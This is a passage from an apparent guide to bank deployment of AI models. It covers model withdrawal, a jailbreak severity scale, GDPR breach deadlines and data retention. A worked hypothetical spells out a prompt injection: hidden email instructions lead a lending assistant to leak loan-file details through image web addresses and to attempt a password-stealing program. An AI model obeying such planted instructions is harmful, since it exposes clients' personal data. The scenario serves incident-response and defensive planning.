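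Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so a customer that had prepared a substitute could carry on. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends listing every system that might call an affected model, including through an alias or automatic selection of the latest version, and recording when access stopped and which model replaced it. A substitute may need its own approval, because the customer's promises about data or testing might not cover it.

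For the bank, the right substitute depends on what has stopped.

| What stops | What should still work | What fails with it |
|---|---|---|
| One model | An older model from the same developer | Any application whose settings still point to the withdrawn model |
| All of one developer's models | Another developer's model | The first developer's older models |
| The bank's AWS account | A service outside AWS, or staff writing letters themselves | Every model on Bedrock |

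Using a second developer requires a second contract and adds another company that may hold client data, so the bank might reserve that option for work it can't pause. For the lending assistant, an older Claude model is probably enough, with loan officers who still know how to write the letters as a last resort. The bank should turn Fable off for an hour every few months to check that the switch works. It should also repeat its prompt injection tests on the substitute.

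Another shutdown is possible. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of a model, and OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute over Fable was partly about how much Amazon's finding mattered, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Two days after the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic developed the scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

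| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives expert-level help, or speeds up experts a lot | Adds nothing to tools an attacker already has |
| Breadth | Works for many targets or kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public, or very easy to find | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

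The total gives one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples of the highest and lowest levels. A public prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a basic database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

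Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could in Anthropic's example, the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems. The capability gain would be high, so reviewers would go on to score the other three axes. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the attacker gains nothing because every scanner already detects it. The capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, even though the model's output is the same.

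This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a CJS-0 result doesn't show that the safeguard works. The technique that exposed an old flaw might also expose a new one, so reviewers should try it on harder tasks before they stop scoring. The baseline can also fall because a rival releases a model with weak safeguards. A jailbreak that gave the same help would then look less serious, although attackers would have two ways to get it.

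Anthropic says weaker models could do everything Fable did in the Amazon finding. If so, the capability gain would be at or near zero. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that answer, since it ran the tests and led work on the scale. Someone outside the company should apply the scale before governments rely on its results.

The scale also doesn't measure harm to a customer's clients. If a planted instruction made a bank's AI model send out a takeover plan, the attacker would gain no new ability to hack anything, so the incident would probably be rated CJS-0, even though it could be the bank's worst of the year.

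### The 72-hour deadline

Under the GDPR, a data breach is a security failure that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks. If a loan officer's AI assistant shows her a guarantor's tax return that she has no right to see, that can be a breach even though the document never leaves the bank.

A processor that becomes aware of a breach must inform the controller without undue delay. The law doesn't set a deadline in hours, so the contract should. A fixed deadline matters more when a product maker stands between the customer and the developer. If the developer takes a day to tell the product maker, and the product maker takes another day to tell its law firm customer, the firm hears two days late, and its clients' data may have been leaking the whole time.

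The controller must normally notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, including weekends, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice describes what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and what the controller is doing about it. If the controller doesn't yet know all this, it can send what it has and add the rest later. If it misses the deadline, it must explain why. When the risk to the people affected is high, the controller must tell them too. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report.

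The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The board allows a short investigation first, but a bank can't postpone the deadline by failing to investigate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a 96-hour deadline that would apply only to high-risk breaches, so the bank's lawyers should check which rule is in force.

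Other rules set shorter or longer deadlines. EU banks must report a major technology incident to their financial supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Under HIPAA, a US hospital must tell patients about a breach without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at most.

### How zero data retention affects the evidence

With zero data retention, the bank's own logs may be the only record of what the assistant read and wrote. Suppose three loan officers used an assistant that leaked data, and each officer could open files on 40 clients, with no overlap. If the bank logged which documents each search returned, it might find that the leak involved one client. Without that log, it would have to consider all 120.

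Text stored by a supplier helps only if the bank requests it before it is deleted. If the supplier deletes text after 30 days and the bank discovers a leak on day 28, the bank has two days to ask for a copy. The bank should also stop the automatic deletion of its own logs as soon as it suspects a leak, because evidence could otherwise be lost while people are still deciding whether there was a breach.

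Zero retention also makes jailbreaks harder to fix. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results, which could show that something was flagged as malware at 10:42, but it normally needs the wording to reproduce the attack. It also can't search the past month's traffic when it learns of a new technique. Anthropic gave this kind of research as a reason for its 30-day rule. A customer with zero retention can help by removing client data from the prompt, checking that the shortened version still causes the jailbreak, and sending it to the developer.

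### One incident at the bank, hour by hour

Suppose the bank has moved its lending assistant from Bedrock to Anthropic's own service, with the standard 30-day retention. A software update has accidentally allowed the draft window to load images from the internet again. A thief has taken over the mailbox of a borrower's accountant and sends the bank an email with hidden instructions for the model to put details from the loan file into an image's web address, then write a program that steals saved passwords.

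| Time | At the bank | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9:10 | A loan officer asks for a summary. The picture loads and sends out the details, then the draft stops halfway. | A classifier blocks the password program. |
| 9:10–10:30 | She tries again, and so do two colleagues. They assume the assistant is broken. | The same account triggers 12 blocks. |
| 10:45 | Nobody has told the security team. | Monitoring flags the account, and a reviewer opens the text. |
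| 11:30 | The security team receives the category, times and request numbers. | The reviewer asks for an explanation within two hours, before restricting the account. |
| 12:15 | The team matches the numbers to its logs. All 12 searches returned the accountant's email. It turns off the assistant and stops log deletion. | |
| 13:00 | Web traffic records show names and loan guarantees in the pictures' addresses. The 72 hours begin. | |
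| 13:20 | The bank reports that its staff did nothing wrong and that the assistant is off. | The reviewer leaves the account open and searches for the same wording elsewhere. |
| 16:00 | Compliance finds that the leak exposed details of three people: a finance director and two directors who personally guaranteed the loan. | Anthropic finds the email's wording in two other customers' traffic and warns them. |
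| Wednesday 10:00 | The bank sends the regulator a first notice and tells the borrower and the three people. | |
| Friday 13:00 | The deadline for the regulator passes. | |

Anthropic's first message is about malware, so the bank's team could start looking for a dishonest employee. Instead, they use the search log to trace the problem to the email. If the bank had recorded only the officers' questions, the team would have seen three people asking for ordinary summaries and might have spent the afternoon interviewing them.

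The 11:30 message probably doesn't start the 72 hours, since it contains nothing about personal data leaving the bank. A more careful reviewer might have noticed the client details in the image URLs and mentioned them. The 72 hours might then have started 90 minutes earlier, but the bank could have turned off the assistant sooner, which matters more. Anthropic handles the text as the bank's processor, so a reviewer who recognises a leak should report it even though their job was to look for malware.

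Suspending the bank's whole account at 10:45 would have stopped the leak before anyone at the bank understood it, but it would also have stopped the bank's other assistants. Suspending only the lending assistant's key would have kept the others running.

### What the two teams need from each other

The bank can tell Anthropic who wrote the hidden text, whether the staff who triggered the blocks are innocent and whether the assistant is still running. Anthropic needs this information to decide what to do about the account, and the bank can provide it without sharing client data. In return, the bank needs the request numbers, the times and anything the reviewer saw that suggests a leak. It should also ask who at Anthropic read the flagged text. That access may be lawful, but if the file concerned a takeover, the bank might have to add the reviewer to its list of people with inside information.

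Once the bank has removed the email and blocked external images, it can test the assistant with a harmless copy of the attack before turning the assistant back on. Anthropic can use the email's wording to improve the model, but the bank shouldn't wait for that, because the next version of the email will be different.

With zero retention, Anthropic might have had only the 12 classifier results and the bank's statement that an email had caused them. It could not have found the other two customers by searching stored text. The bank could still have sent Anthropic the hidden instructions without the loan details, and Anthropic could have checked new traffic for those instructions.

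The lending assistant runs on Bedrock, so AWS would have held the text, and the bank itself might have had to report the attack to Anthropic. Anthropic's HackerOne programme is for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it might accept the part about stealing passwords but not the part that leaked the loan file. Before an incident, the bank should get a named contact at both AWS and Anthropic and ask each company to confirm that it accepts reports of injected instructions.
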